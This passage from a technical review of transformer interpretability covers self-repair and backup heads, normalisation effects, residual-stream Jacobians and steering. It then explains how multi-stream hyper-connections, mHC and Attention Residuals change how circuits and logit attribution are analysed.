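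In the real two-layer model, including the two-head paths reduced the loss only slightly. Elhage and colleagues concluded that anyone studying this model should focus on the direct path and on single heads, especially those in the second layer.

The second layer can still depend on the first, because the fixed attention patterns already include the effects of Q- and K-composition. An induction head, for example, counts as a single-head path here.

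There are also good reasons to expect a different result in larger models. A model with 12 layers of 12 heads has 144 single heads, 9,504 paths through two heads and 380,160 through three, so there are far more long paths that could be useful. Elhage and colleagues suspected that these paths matter more in large models. Most large models also have MLP blocks, which are non-linear, so the procedure can't separate the paths that run through them.

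### The indirect-object circuit

The best-known circuit in a language model is in GPT-2 Small. In 2022, Kevin Wang and others studied sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". They traced the answer to a few "name-mover" heads, which attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Earlier heads detect that "John" occurs twice, and another group, the S-inhibition heads, uses this information to reduce the name movers' attention to "John".

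Removing the name movers harms the model's performance much less than expected, because eight backup name movers compensate. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a normal gap of 2.57 between the logits of the right and the wrong name. Ablating the three main name movers changes that gap by only 0.28, or about 11%. Ablating the main heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

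Backups like these are easy to miss. Suppose a main head adds 2 to the correct logit, and a backup adds 2 only if the main head has not. Deleting either head leaves the logit at 2, and deleting both lowers it to 0. In the intact model, the backup looks exactly like a head that does nothing. Gong and colleagues proved that no score based only on each component's activation, derivative and single ablation in the intact model can always distinguish a backup from a head that does nothing.

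Their method therefore measures each candidate twice. It ablates the candidate in the intact model, ablates it again after removing the main heads, and ranks candidates by how much the effect grows:

growth = (effect with the main heads removed) − (effect with the main heads present)

The effect here is the size of the change in the logits, with each logit's change weighted by how much it matters for the output probabilities. Ranking GPT-2 Small's remaining 141 heads this way identified the eight known backups with an AUC of 0.941. The best method that used only the intact model reached 0.665.

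Gong and colleagues tested whether the ranking only reflected how badly the ablation had disturbed the model. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those whose removal did similar damage at similar depth. When the method started from the 16 best matches, it found the backups with an AUC of only 0.40, slightly worse than chance. The researchers also removed the main heads while holding the recovered heads at their normal outputs, so that those heads could not react to the removal. The gap between the two names then fell sharply, which is good evidence that the recovered heads compensate for the loss.

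A list of known backups to check against exists only for GPT-2, but in eight other models, the method's additions to circuits did better than random additions of the same size.

### Self-repair in larger models

This kind of compensation is called self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) showed that it also occurs beyond GPT-2 Small and sentences about Mary and John. They used a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family and 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. For every layer, they compared its direct effect on the logit of the model's top answer with the total effect of resample-ablating it.

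In most layers, the total effect of ablation was smaller than the loss of the layer's own contribution, even though ablating a layer may also break later blocks that depend on it. Ablating the attention block in layer 18, for example, made the attention block in layer 20 contribute more. Late MLP blocks, which normally pushed the top answer's logit down, pushed it down less. These reactions were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit.

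The compensation was also quite regular. At layer 23 of 32, a linear fit on the ablated block's direct effect explained 92% of the variance in later compensation across prompts. By that depth, nearly all of the compensation came from MLP blocks erasing less. In the early layers, by contrast, ablation had large total effects and almost no direct effect, because later blocks build on what early layers write.

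Wang and others had suggested that models learn backups because of dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of the network. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary. McGrath and colleagues guessed that gradient descent itself occasionally breaks a component and so favors robustness, but they did not test this.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, turned from whole layers to single heads and from factual prompts to ordinary training text. They define self-repair as

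self-repair = (change in logit) − (change in the head's direct effect)

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. In the two-token example, self-repair is −0.16 − (−1.60) = 1.44.

They found self-repair in many later heads across several model families, but it was incomplete and very noisy. For the same head, later components might compensate for almost none of the lost effect on one token and more than all of it on another, in which case the model did better without the head. For some heads with large direct effects, they saw no clear relation between the direct effect and the change in the logit. These results are less regular than the straight line at layer 23, perhaps because ordinary text varies more than a set of similar factual prompts.

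### The part due to normalisation

Even heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B showed self-repair. This model runs attention and MLP blocks in parallel, so only the final normalisation and the unembedding come after those heads. The self-repair must therefore come from the normalisation. Rushing and Nanda, like McGrath and colleagues, hold the scale of the final normalisation fixed when they compute direct effects, so any change in that scale counts as self-repair.

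If S is the scale that the final normalisation divides by before the ablation, and S′ the scale afterwards, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · (change in direct effect)

The output of a head that promotes the correct token tends to point in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it shortens the stream and makes S′ smaller than S. Dividing by the smaller S′ enlarges every remaining contribution. Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and the ablation shrinks the scale so that S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21 instead of −0.5. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the loss, without any other component replacing the head's contribution.

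Among the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M mattered most, the scale shrank on 91% with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Zero ablation can shorten the residual stream so much that deleting a helpful head raises the correct token's logit. Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding zero ablation or freezing the normalisation.

On average, they attribute about 30% to normalisation. This figure is a share of the head's direct effect, with each token's value capped between 0% and 100%, although the paper sometimes describes it as a share of the self-repair. They treat it as a sign that the effect exists rather than a precise estimate.

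### Backups or counterweights

After a head is deleted, a later component can compensate by taking over the head's function or by no longer counteracting it. McGrath and colleagues illustrate the difference with an output y = x + f, where x is the deleted contribution and f is the later component's. If f is zero while x is present and takes on x's original value after the deletion, the output doesn't change, and f is a true backup. If f = −x, f only cancels x, so the output is zero before and after the deletion.

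Head 3 in the toy model is an eraser, and Rushing and Nanda found many neurons like it. When they ablated a head in Pythia-160M, the neuron that compensated most was usually one that had been lowering the correct logit and now lowered it less. A few neurons often accounted for much of the repair. In Llama-7B, whose MLP blocks have 11,008 neurons each, the neuron that compensated most made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined. But different neurons compensated on different prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten for more than 16% of the tokens.

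There is also evidence for true backups. GPT-2 Small's backup name movers copy names without any ablation on other kinds of text, and also when they receive the stream that the main name movers normally read. Rushing and Nanda suggest that many heads could do the same job, and that the first one to do it leaves a signal in the stream that the job is done. When they added three times a head's output to its own input in GPT-2 Medium, the head's direct effect fell, as this idea predicts. But previous-token heads and induction heads did not seem to have such backups.

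Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most apparent repair is erasure that was there all along. An ordinary ablation can't show this, because it compares only two states. They varied the strength of a signal instead. Their prompts were pairs of statements, one true and one false, and in each of four models they found one or two neurons responsible for 53% to 57% of the model's verdict. They then set these neurons to values along a scale λ:

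- λ = 1 is the neuron's normal activation.
- λ = 0 is halfway between its activations on the two statements.
- λ = −1 is its activation on the opposite statement.

If a neuron's activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, then setting it to zero on the true statement corresponds to λ = −2. Zero ablation would push the neuron well past its value on the false statement instead of removing the signal.

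If a later component were a dormant backup, its contribution should stay flat until the signal gets weak enough and then rise. Ahmad and colleagues found that contributions mostly followed a straight line:

contribution = own + γ · λ

where "own" is what the component contributes regardless of the signal, and γ is fixed. A component with a negative γ is a counterweight. It opposes the signal in the intact model, and opposes it less as the signal weakens. Of the 81 later neurons and directions they tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. One neuron in Gemma 2 went from a contribution of −2.1 in the normal model to +3.9 when the signal was strongly inverted.

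Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line at λ = 1, 0 and −1 and checked it at λ = 0.5 and −0.5. At those two values, the lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variance, depending on the model. That makes a sudden switch unlikely, though other smooth curves might fit as well. They chose 81 components whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the proportion of counterweights may not hold for components in general.

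In GPT-2 Small's indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads that could be tested followed a line, and all seven opposed the signal. Some of what looks like backup in that circuit is therefore probably a drop in this opposition. The circuit may still contain true backups, since three heads did not fit a line, and a head that opposes the signal on these sentences could still move names on others.

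Ahmad and colleagues found that normalisation accounted for at most 4.5% of the responses they checked. This may be consistent with the 30% that Rushing and Nanda found, because Ahmad and colleagues changed one or two neurons within a mostly natural range. That should alter the stream's length less than removing a head's whole update on the tokens where it matters most.

### How small changes travel

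Later blocks respond linearly to very small changes, so multiplying the Jacobians of all layers shows how such a change to the stream before the first layer affects the final stream.

In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) computed these products for three models on 1,000 Wikipedia passages and measured the products' effective rank. They base the shares on squared singular values, which gives lower effective ranks than the version used earlier for attention updates.

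| Model | Stream dimensions | Effective rank over the full depth |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 6.7 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 2,560 | 5.9 |
| OLMo 3 7B, trained | 4,096 | about 42 |
| OLMo 3 7B, untrained | 4,096 | about 326 |

In Llama, the last layer alone has an effective rank of about 436, and the figure falls as more of the layers below it are included. The untrained OLMo model, which has the same architecture, shows no comparable collapse, so the collapse comes from training. The calculation for Llama and OLMo kept only 512 directions at each step, so the untrained figure could not have exceeded 512 and may be too low. The reported figures for the two OLMo checkpoints differ by a factor of eight, although the paper describes the difference as two orders of magnitude.

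Much of the collapse comes from layers that read along one direction and write strongly along another. Take the matrix

[1 10; 0 1]

The matrix with rows (1, 10) and (0, 1) stretches some vectors about tenfold, even though both of its eigenvalues are 1. It turns (0, 1) into (10, 1), and its singular values are about 10.1 and 0.1. Without the 10, it would be the identity and treat all directions equally. Fernando and Guitchounts removed the part corresponding to the 10 from every layer's average Jacobian in Llama and left the eigenvalues alone. The effective rank rose from 7.1 to 45.4. When they instead replaced that part with random numbers of the same overall size, the effective rank rose to 216, so it depends on the part's trained structure and not just its size.

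A low effective rank means that a few directions are amplified much more than the rest, but the others need not vanish. For example, four singular values of 10, 1, 1 and 1 have an effective rank of about 1.2 by this formula, although a change along any of the last three directions arrives at full size. The paper's conclusion that only about seven input directions "survive end-to-end" in Llama is therefore stronger than the measurement supports.

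The calculation also gives each block a single token, so the attention pattern can't change and nothing can pass between positions. In a real text, a small change might alter the attention pattern or spread to other positions, and these Jacobians leave out those effects.

### Adding a steering vector

A steering vector is usually the average difference between a model's activations on two sets of inputs, such as polite and rude replies. The effect of adding it to the residual stream is hard to predict, and the evidence on self-repair and Jacobians suggests several reasons.

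Later layers can amplify some directions more than others. Suppose they multiply direction 1 by 10 and leave direction 2 unchanged. The vector (0.1, 1), which points almost entirely along direction 2, then becomes (1, 1). A small unintended component of a steering vector can therefore have as much influence as the part the researcher wanted. For the same reason, two quite different vectors added in an early layer could change the output in similar ways. Fernando and Guitchounts did not test steering, so these conclusions are inferences from their measurements.

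The low effective rank doesn't mean only seven kinds of steering are possible. Zahedi and colleagues could usually make Gemma 3 output a chosen word by adding that word's logit-lens direction, so the directions for different words evidently had distinct effects on the output. Those additions were large, whereas a Jacobian describes the effects of only very small ones.

A later head can cancel part of the change. If 1 is added to coordinate 3 before head 3 runs, only 0.1 of it remains at the end, whereas all of it remains if it is added afterwards. Making a larger change does not always solve this, because Ahmad and colleagues found that the responses of later components levelled off once they pushed the signal beyond the opposite statement's value. A line fitted to moderate changes will therefore mispredict the effect of strong steering.

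The effect of an added vector also depends on the layer. Late layers' Jacobians are closer to the identity, so a vector added there reaches the end of the stream with less change, but fewer blocks remain to act on it. The stream's norm usually grows with depth, so a vector of fixed length is smaller relative to the stream in later layers.

Researchers can also steer by taking something away. Żukowska and colleagues did this for CLIP, a model that matches images with text and can mistake an object for a word written on it. They found the circuit that carries this error, computed an average direction v for each component in it, and subtracted that direction from the component's update h:

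h′ = h − α · max(c, 0) · v, with c = (h · v) / |v|²

where α sets the strength. With v = (1, 0) and α = 1, an update of (3, 1) becomes (0, 1), while (−3, 1) stays as it is because it already points away from v. They report that this makes CLIP more robust to written words. Because the subtraction applies only to components in the circuit, updates from all the others enter the sum as they normally would, although later components may still react to the change.

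## Rules that replace the plain sum

The methods described so far assume that every update enters the residual stream with a weight of one and that all later blocks read the same sum. Several large models from 2026 don't work this way. Some carry several residual streams side by side and learn how much each block reads from and writes to each stream. Others store earlier updates separately, so each block can take its own weighted average of them.

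### Several streams at once

Zhu, Huang and colleagues at ByteDance introduced the multi-stream design in *Hyper-Connections* (2024). They objected that both pre-norm and post-norm fix in advance how much a block's output counts relative to its input, and they wanted the network to learn this weighting.

Their network starts with n copies of the embedding, stacked as the rows of a matrix X. Each row is one stream. A block F, which here includes its own normalisation, updates them all:

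X′ = H_res X + h_post F(h_pre X)

The n read weights in h_pre combine the streams into one vector of ordinary width. The block computes a single update u from this vector, and the n write weights in h_post set how much of u each stream receives. The n × n matrix H_res mixes the old streams. After the last layer, the network sums the streams and passes the result to the final normalisation and the unembedding. With one stream and all weights equal to one, the rule reduces to the standard x + F(x).

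For an example with two streams, take position B from the two-token text. Both streams start as (0, 1, 0, 0), and the attention block's update is (0, −0.45, 0.8, 0), as before. With write weights of 1.8 and 0.2 and no mixing, the streams become

stream 1: (0, 0.19, 1.44, 0)

stream 2: (0, 0.91, 0.16, 0)

A later block that reads only stream 1 gets mostly information about A, and one that reads only stream 2 gets mostly information about the current token. In an ordinary model, both blocks would read the same vector, (0, 0.55, 0.8, 0). If the second write weight were zero, the attention block's output would not affect a block that reads only stream 2. Zhu and colleagues point out that a model can learn to run attention and MLP blocks in parallel this way.

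The weights can be fixed after training, or the network can compute part of them from the current streams, so they vary from token to token. The table shows results for the second kind in a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on 500 billion tokens.

| Streams | Validation loss | Average benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary residual connection | 2.811 | 62.5% |
| 1 | 2.819 | 62.3% |
| 2 | 2.802 | 63.0% |
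| 4 | 2.781 | 63.8% |
| 8 | 2.778 | 62.8% |

Learned weights did not help with a single stream, so the benefit depends on having several. Increasing the number of streams from four to eight added almost nothing. A mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters and four streams reached the same loss 1.8 times faster than the ordinary design. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the inputs of neighbouring layers became less alike, which suggests that each layer changed its input more.

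### Why free mixing fails

Every mixing matrix between two blocks multiplies the streams' contents as they pass from the earlier block to the later one. In an ordinary model, the equivalent product of matrices is the identity. If every row of every mixing matrix summed to 1.1, a signal present equally in all streams would grow about 3,000-fold over 84 blocks, while row sums of 0.9 would shrink it to about one seven-thousandth of its original size.

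*mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues at DeepSeek, 2025) reports this kind of growth in a model with 27 billion parameters. The largest row and column sums of the product, in absolute value, reached peaks of 3,000. The loss jumped around step 12,000, when the gradients were also unstable.

Their solution, manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), makes H_res doubly stochastic, meaning that it has no negative entries and that every row and every column sums to one. With two streams, such a matrix always has the form

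[1 − p  p; p  1 − p]

The rows sum to one, so each new stream is a weighted average of the old ones. The columns also sum to one, so mixing redistributes each old stream without changing its total contribution. A product of doubly stochastic matrices is itself doubly stochastic, so the mixing cannot amplify a signal at any depth. The identity matrix also meets these conditions, but it would stop the streams from exchanging information.

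To get such a matrix, the network first exponentiates the raw entries to make them positive, then repeatedly divides each column by its sum and each row by its sum. This is the Sinkhorn–Knopp algorithm, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) specifies 20 rounds. If the exponentiated matrix is [3 1; 1 1], one round gives [0.60 0.40; 0.33 0.67]. The rows sum to one, but the columns sum to 0.93 and 1.07. Further rounds approach [0.63 0.37; 0.37 0.63].

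### A plain sum inside the streams

The constraint on the columns has a useful consequence. Let s be the total of all the streams and c the sum of the write weights. Adding up the rows of the update rule, with **1** for a column of ones, gives

s′ = **1**ᵀH_res X + (**1**ᵀh_post) u = s + c u

The mixing matrix doesn't change the total of the streams because each of its columns sums to one. The separate streams follow a complicated rule, but their total still changes by simply adding the update multiplied by c. In the example, c is 1.8 + 0.2 = 2, and the total goes from (0, 2, 0, 0) to (0, 1.1, 1.6, 0). Mixing the streams with p = 0.1 then turns them into (0, 0.26, 1.31, 0) and (0, 0.84, 0.29, 0), which have the same total.

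If the model adds up its streams at the end, as in the design of Zhu and colleagues, the final vector is n times the embedding plus each update multiplied by its own c. In DeepSeek-V4 each write weight lies between 0 and 2, so with four streams c can range from 0 to 8, and it varies between tokens. A model that weighted its streams unequally at the end would need different multipliers.

The identity holds only approximately in practice. Each round in DeepSeek-V4 ends by normalising the rows, which leaves small errors in the columns, and the derivation relies on the columns. Yang and Gao (2026) warn in *mHC-lite* that these errors can accumulate with depth. The Decoder's *New DeepSeek technique balances signal flow and learning capacity* gives a gain of about 1.6 for the constrained model, which is far below 3,000 but above the 1 that exact matrices would give. Yang and Gao build the matrix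 as a weighted average of permutations, so every row and column sums to exactly 1. For two streams, the matrix is (1 − p) times the identity matrix plus p times a swap. They report that this method performs at least as well.

### Whether the mixing is needed

Xie and colleagues found that most of the gain came from mixing. Adding a learned H_res lowered the loss by 0.022. Adding learned read weights brought the total reduction to 0.025, and adding learned write weights brought it to 0.027. But they added the parts only in this order and never tested learned read and write weights without mixing. With equal read and write weights and no mixing, all streams stay identical, so learned read weights can't help until something makes the streams differ.

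*GHC* (2026) tests the missing combination and reports that fixing H_res to the identity performs comparably to mHC with less overhead. *On the Design of Hyper-Connections* (2026) suggests this is because the Sinkhorn constraint, which makes mixing safe, also reduces its benefit. In that paper, learned reading and writing help, and so does unconstrained mixing. Averaging the streams makes them more alike, as attention does with tokens. At p = 0.1, the difference between two streams falls to 11% of its initial value after ten blocks unless the blocks write different amounts to each.

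*How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how many streams a block effectively uses in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 43 layers and four streams. The measure is 1 / Σ p_j², where p_j is stream j's share of the read or write weights. Four equal shares give 4, while shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 1.9. The average was 2.0 for reading and 1.8 for writing.

The dominant streams changed partway through the network. Between them, two of the four streams received the largest read weight at 32 of the 44 blocks in layers 0 to 21, and the other two did at 36 of the 42 blocks after that. The streams stayed distinct, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.40 after the first layer. By Zhao and colleagues' measure, they mixed mostly in the first half of the network, where each new stream took on average about 9% of its content from the other three, compared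 with about 2% in the second half.

They then changed the weights of the trained model without retraining it. When they dropped some read or write weights, they scaled up the rest to keep the sum the same.

| Change | Perplexity | Average score on six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.16 | 84.2% |
| Read from the top three streams only | 11.42 | 83.8% |
| Write to the top three streams only | 11.46 | 84.2% |
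| Read from the top two streams only | 12.51 | 81.3% |
| Write to the top two streams only | 12.72 | 77.6% |
| No mixing in layers 22–42 | 11.37 | 84.3% |
| No mixing in any layer | 15.88 | 80.9% |
| Average mixing matrices in layers 0–21 | 11.18 | 84.0% |

The model needs more than two streams for some tasks, even though the effective count is two. When each block wrote to only two streams, the score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, fell from 95.8% to 58.2%, while knowledge questions in MMLU were unaffected.

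Removing the mixing from layers 0 to 21 alone raised perplexity by 41%, so this model depends heavily on its early mixing. This isn't evidence against *GHC*, because a model trained without mixing can adapt to its absence. The last row of the table is more relevant to interpretability. Replacing each early mixing matrix with its average over many texts did almost no harm, so one can treat the early mixing as fixed and focus on the read and write weights.

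### A weighted average over depth

In March 2026, Chen and colleagues, the Kimi Team at Moonshot AI, proposed Attention Residuals (AttnRes), which go further and abandon the running sum. The team compares depth in a network with time in a recurrent network, which reads a text one token at a time and compresses everything it has read into a single state. Attention replaced that state with direct access to every earlier token. The residual stream is also a single state, and the team wanted to give blocks the same kind of access to earlier updates.

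Some researchers see three problems with the plain sum. Attention and MLP blocks have to read the same mixture of earlier outputs, even if different mixtures would suit them better. A later block can't recover information that the addition has cancelled. And because the growing sum dilutes each update, late blocks have to produce ever larger updates to have any influence.

Let u_0 be the embedding and u_i the update of block i. In the full version, block l reads

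x_l = Σ_i α_il u_i, for i from 0 to l − 1

with weights

α_il = exp(w_l · RMSNorm(u_i)) / Σ_j exp(w_l · RMSNorm(u_j))

The vector w_l is a learned query for block l and is the same for every text. The weights still vary with the text because the updates do. Normalising the updates when computing the scores keeps large updates from getting more weight just because they are large. The weighting is done separately at each position, so it mixes information across depths, while the ordinary attention blocks mix it across tokens.

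Training starts with every w_l at zero, so all weights are equal. Each block's input is then the plain sum divided by the number of terms, and the block's normalisation removes that factor. The untrained network therefore computes the same function as an ordinary pre-norm transformer.

After training, two blocks can read very different mixtures. In the two-token example, a block that weights the embedding by 0.2 and the update by 0.8 reads (0, −0.16, 0.64, 0), while a block with those weights swapped reads (0, 0.71, 0.16, 0).

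How much a later update erases an earlier one also depends on the reader. Suppose one block writes 0.8 to coordinate 3 and a later one writes −0.72. A plain sum leaves 0.08, but a reader that gives the first update a weight of 0.5 and the second a weight of 0.1 gets 0.40 − 0.07 = 0.33. The weights are always positive, so a reader cannot subtract one update from another.

The full version has to keep every update available, which takes a lot of resources when a model is spread over many machines. Block AttnRes, a less demanding version, divides the network into about eight groups of consecutive layers and adds up the updates within each group as usual. Each layer takes a weighted average of the embedding, the sums of all finished groups, and the partial sum of its own group. A later layer therefore gives the same weight to all updates from the same group.

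In a 16-layer model, each block gave the most weight to the output just before it, but some blocks also gave weight to much earlier outputs. The embedding kept a noticeable weight at all depths, especially in the inputs to attention.

### How the rules compare

Chen and colleagues trained models of five sizes with each rule. They used the settings that worked best for the ordinary model, which should give it an advantage. The parameter counts in the table include only parameters active for each token, and the last column is for a version of mHC.

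| Parameters | Tokens | Plain sum | Grouped AttnRes | Full AttnRes | mHC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 194M | 38.7B | 1.931 | 1.909 | 1.899 | 1.906 |
| 241M | 45.4B | 1.895 | 1.875 | 1.874 | 1.869 |
| 296M | 62.1B | 1.829 | 1.809 | 1.804 | 1.807 |
| 436M | 87.9B | 1.766 | 1.746 | 1.737 | 1.747 |
| 528M | 119.0B | 1.719 | 1.693 | 1.692 | 1.694 |

Both alternatives had lower loss than the plain sum at every model size. The Kimi Team estimate from fitted curves that an ordinary model would need 1.25 times as much compute to match grouped AttnRes. The difference between the two alternatives is much smaller, and mHC had the lowest loss at 241 million parameters, so these runs don't clearly show which one is better.

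The largest test compared two models, each with 48 billion parameters (3 billion active per token) and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Grouped AttnRes matched or beat the plain sum on all 15 benchmarks. MMLU rose from 73.5 to 74.6, a set of competition math problems from 53.5 to 57.1, and GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, from 36.9 to 44.4. The GPQA-Diamond gain is the largest but also one of the noisiest, because the test has only 198 questions, so the consistency across benchmarks is better evidence than this one gain.

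*How Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections Boost Large Model Training Efficiency*, a secondary summary on besthub.dev, reports that mHC lowered the loss by 0.021 at 27 billion parameters. It also reports gains over unconstrained hyper-connections of 2.1% on BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks, and 2.3% on DROP, a reading test. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), from another developer, reports that in models of 5 to 15 billion parameters, the grouped version of AttnRes lowered the loss by about 0.017 and raised the score on English grade-school math problems by 4.9 points.

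These rules add moderate overhead. Xie and colleagues measured 6.7% more training time for mHC with four streams. Chen and colleagues report that grouped AttnRes adds less than 4% in training and less than 2% at inference. They also estimate that, per block, the plain sum moves 3 times the stream's width in data to and from memory, grouped AttnRes 5.5 times and mHC 34 times. *Multi-Gate Residuals* (2026) criticises full AttnRes for its memory and communication needs, and hyper-connections for putting too many operations on the residual path.

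Chen and colleagues found that splitting the vector into 16 parts with separate depth weights raised the loss slightly, from 1.746 to 1.752. They concluded that an update is relevant to a reader as a whole or not at all. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) uses such a split and reports better results than hyper-connections at three model sizes. This disagreement matters for interpretability because separate weights let a reader change an update's direction as well as its size.

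In the 436-million-parameter model, more than half of the gain remained when each block used the same weights on every text. Replacing the computed weights with learned constants raised the loss from 1.737 to 1.749, compared with 1.766 for the baseline. But DenseFormer, an older design that also uses constants, had a loss of 1.767 in the same comparison, so the details of how a model learns such constants seem to matter.

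### Models that use them

| Model | Date | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro and V4-Flash | April 2026 | mHC, four streams |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | AttnRes |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | August 2026 | Four streams with gated reading, no mixing |
| Hy4-preview (Tencent) | By September 2026 | Four streams, no mixing |
| AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base | November 2026 | Grouped AttnRes |

The two DeepSeek models have 1.6 trillion and 284 billion parameters and were trained on more than 32 trillion tokens. Raschka confirms that both use four streams. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) lists Kimi K3 as having 2.8 trillion parameters and 93 layers. Each layer adds two updates, so if a model of that depth used about eight groups, the number Chen and colleagues settled on, a typical group would contain about 23 updates.

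*On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) describes a 125-billion-parameter model that leaves out mixing to reduce memory traffic during generation. The Qwen team also tried letting each block use only its two most heavily weighted streams. This barely raised pretraining loss but did more harm as training went on, which fits the drop that Zhao and colleagues saw with two streams. Computing the read and write weights from the current streams barely lowered the loss but clearly improved benchmark scores.

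### What survives for interpretability

In all these models, what a block reads is still a sum over earlier updates. For block l,

x_l = Σ_i m_il u_i

where m_il is the weight that update i has for this particular reader. *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (2026) describes the plain sum and both alternatives in similar terms, as different ways of mixing over depth. The table gives the weight of a block's update under each rule.

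| Rule | Weight m_il |
|---|---|
| Plain sum | 1 |
| Hyper-connections | h_pre(l) · H_res(l−1) … H_res(i+1) · h_post(i) |
| Full AttnRes | α_il |
| Grouped AttnRes | the weight that block l gives to the group containing i |

So we can still split a recorded input exactly if we also record the weights. In the two-stream example, after mixing with p = 0.1, the attention update has a weight of 1.64 for a block that reads only stream 1 and 0.36 for a block that reads only stream 2. The embedding has a weight of 1 for both. Normalising the input doesn't remove this difference, because it rescales the embedding and the update together.

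An update therefore has no single size that applies to all later blocks, and comparing its length with that of "the stream" no longer measures how much it changes their input. Virtual weights must also be multiplied by m_il, which can vary with the text. In unconstrained hyper-connections these multipliers can be negative and could turn a positive connection into a negative one, but in mHC and AttnRes they are never negative.

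DeepSeek-V4-Flash may be more regular than this suggests. At a given block, about 87% of the tokens in a text had their largest read weight on the same stream. The figure for write weights was about 90%. These figures don't measure how much the weights themselves vary, but average weights might be a reasonable starting point for tracing connections in that model.

Qwen's design reads the streams through a gate that rescales each coordinate separately, so m_il becomes a list of numbers. Rotating the stream would then change what the gate does, so the argument that no set of coordinates is special does not apply to this model.

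Direct logit attribution also still works. For the last read before the unembedding, we multiply each update by its recorded weight and score it as before, freezing both the weights and the normalisation scale. Freezing again only approximates what would happen without an update, and the accuracy of the approximation depends on the rule.

In full AttnRes, deleting one update changes all the remaining weights in any single read by the same factor, because the ratio between two weights depends only on their two updates and the reader's query. The normalisation removes that factor exactly. With groups, this no longer holds. Suppose a group contains the updates (3, 0) and (0, 3), and the reader's query is (1, 0). The group's score is 1. Deleting the second update raises the score to 1.41, which increases the group's weight by half relative to the other groups, even though the deleted update was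 at right angles to the query. Hyper-connections with computed weights are harder still, because the network computes all the weights from all the streams together. Any of these weight changes could look like self-repair.

The logit lens is harder to carry over because it needs a running sum that ends in the final vector. Under mHC, the total of the streams can serve as that sum if the model adds them at the end. One can also apply the lens to each stream separately, but the results may disagree. In the earlier toy logits, P's logit is coordinate 2 and Q's is twice coordinate 3. With these, before mixing, stream 1 in the example favours Q (P 0.19, Q 2.88), stream 2 favours P (P 0.91, Q 0.32), and the total favours Q.

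Full AttnRes has no running sum. The input of block 20 is a mixture made for that block, and block 21 may receive a quite different one. Instead of reading a block's input, one could apply the weights of the final read to the updates written so far, which at least ends at the model's actual logits. The Jacobian lens doesn't need a plain sum, since it only uses derivatives, but someone still has to choose which vector to differentiate with respect to. With four streams, that vector could be four times as long.

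These rules also complicate steering. In an ordinary model, a vector added before block 20 remains in the stream for every later block. In full AttnRes, a vector added to the input of block 20 reaches later blocks only through that block's update. To make it available to all of them, one has to add it to a stored update, which can change that update's weights, or supply it as an extra source. With hyper-connections, one has to choose how much to add to each stream. *Depth Memory* (2026) notes that a block changes all the streams by a rank-one matrix, so every stream receives a multiple of the same vector. Adding a steering vector to the streams in proportion to some block's write weights would therefore imitate a normal update most closely.

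Few published studies have tried any of this. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026), a causal study of hyper-connection streams, notes that most interpretability methods assume a single stream and so do not transfer directly. Zhao and colleagues measured how a large released model uses its streams but did not look for features or circuits. No lens or circuit study of Kimi K3 or DeepSeek-V4 appears to have come out by early December 2026.

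The few results on what separate streams do are mixed. Zhao and colleagues report that earlier work on hyper-connection models with 120 and 360 million parameters found that interpretable features gathered in one dominant stream. *Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections for Parameter-Efficient Finetuning* (2026) used mHC to fine-tune a model, applied the logit lens to each stream, and switched off one stream's weights at a time. It tested subject–verb agreement, capital cities, indirect-object sentences and phrase completion, and found little evidence of a dominant stream, since the stream that mattered most varied with the prompt.
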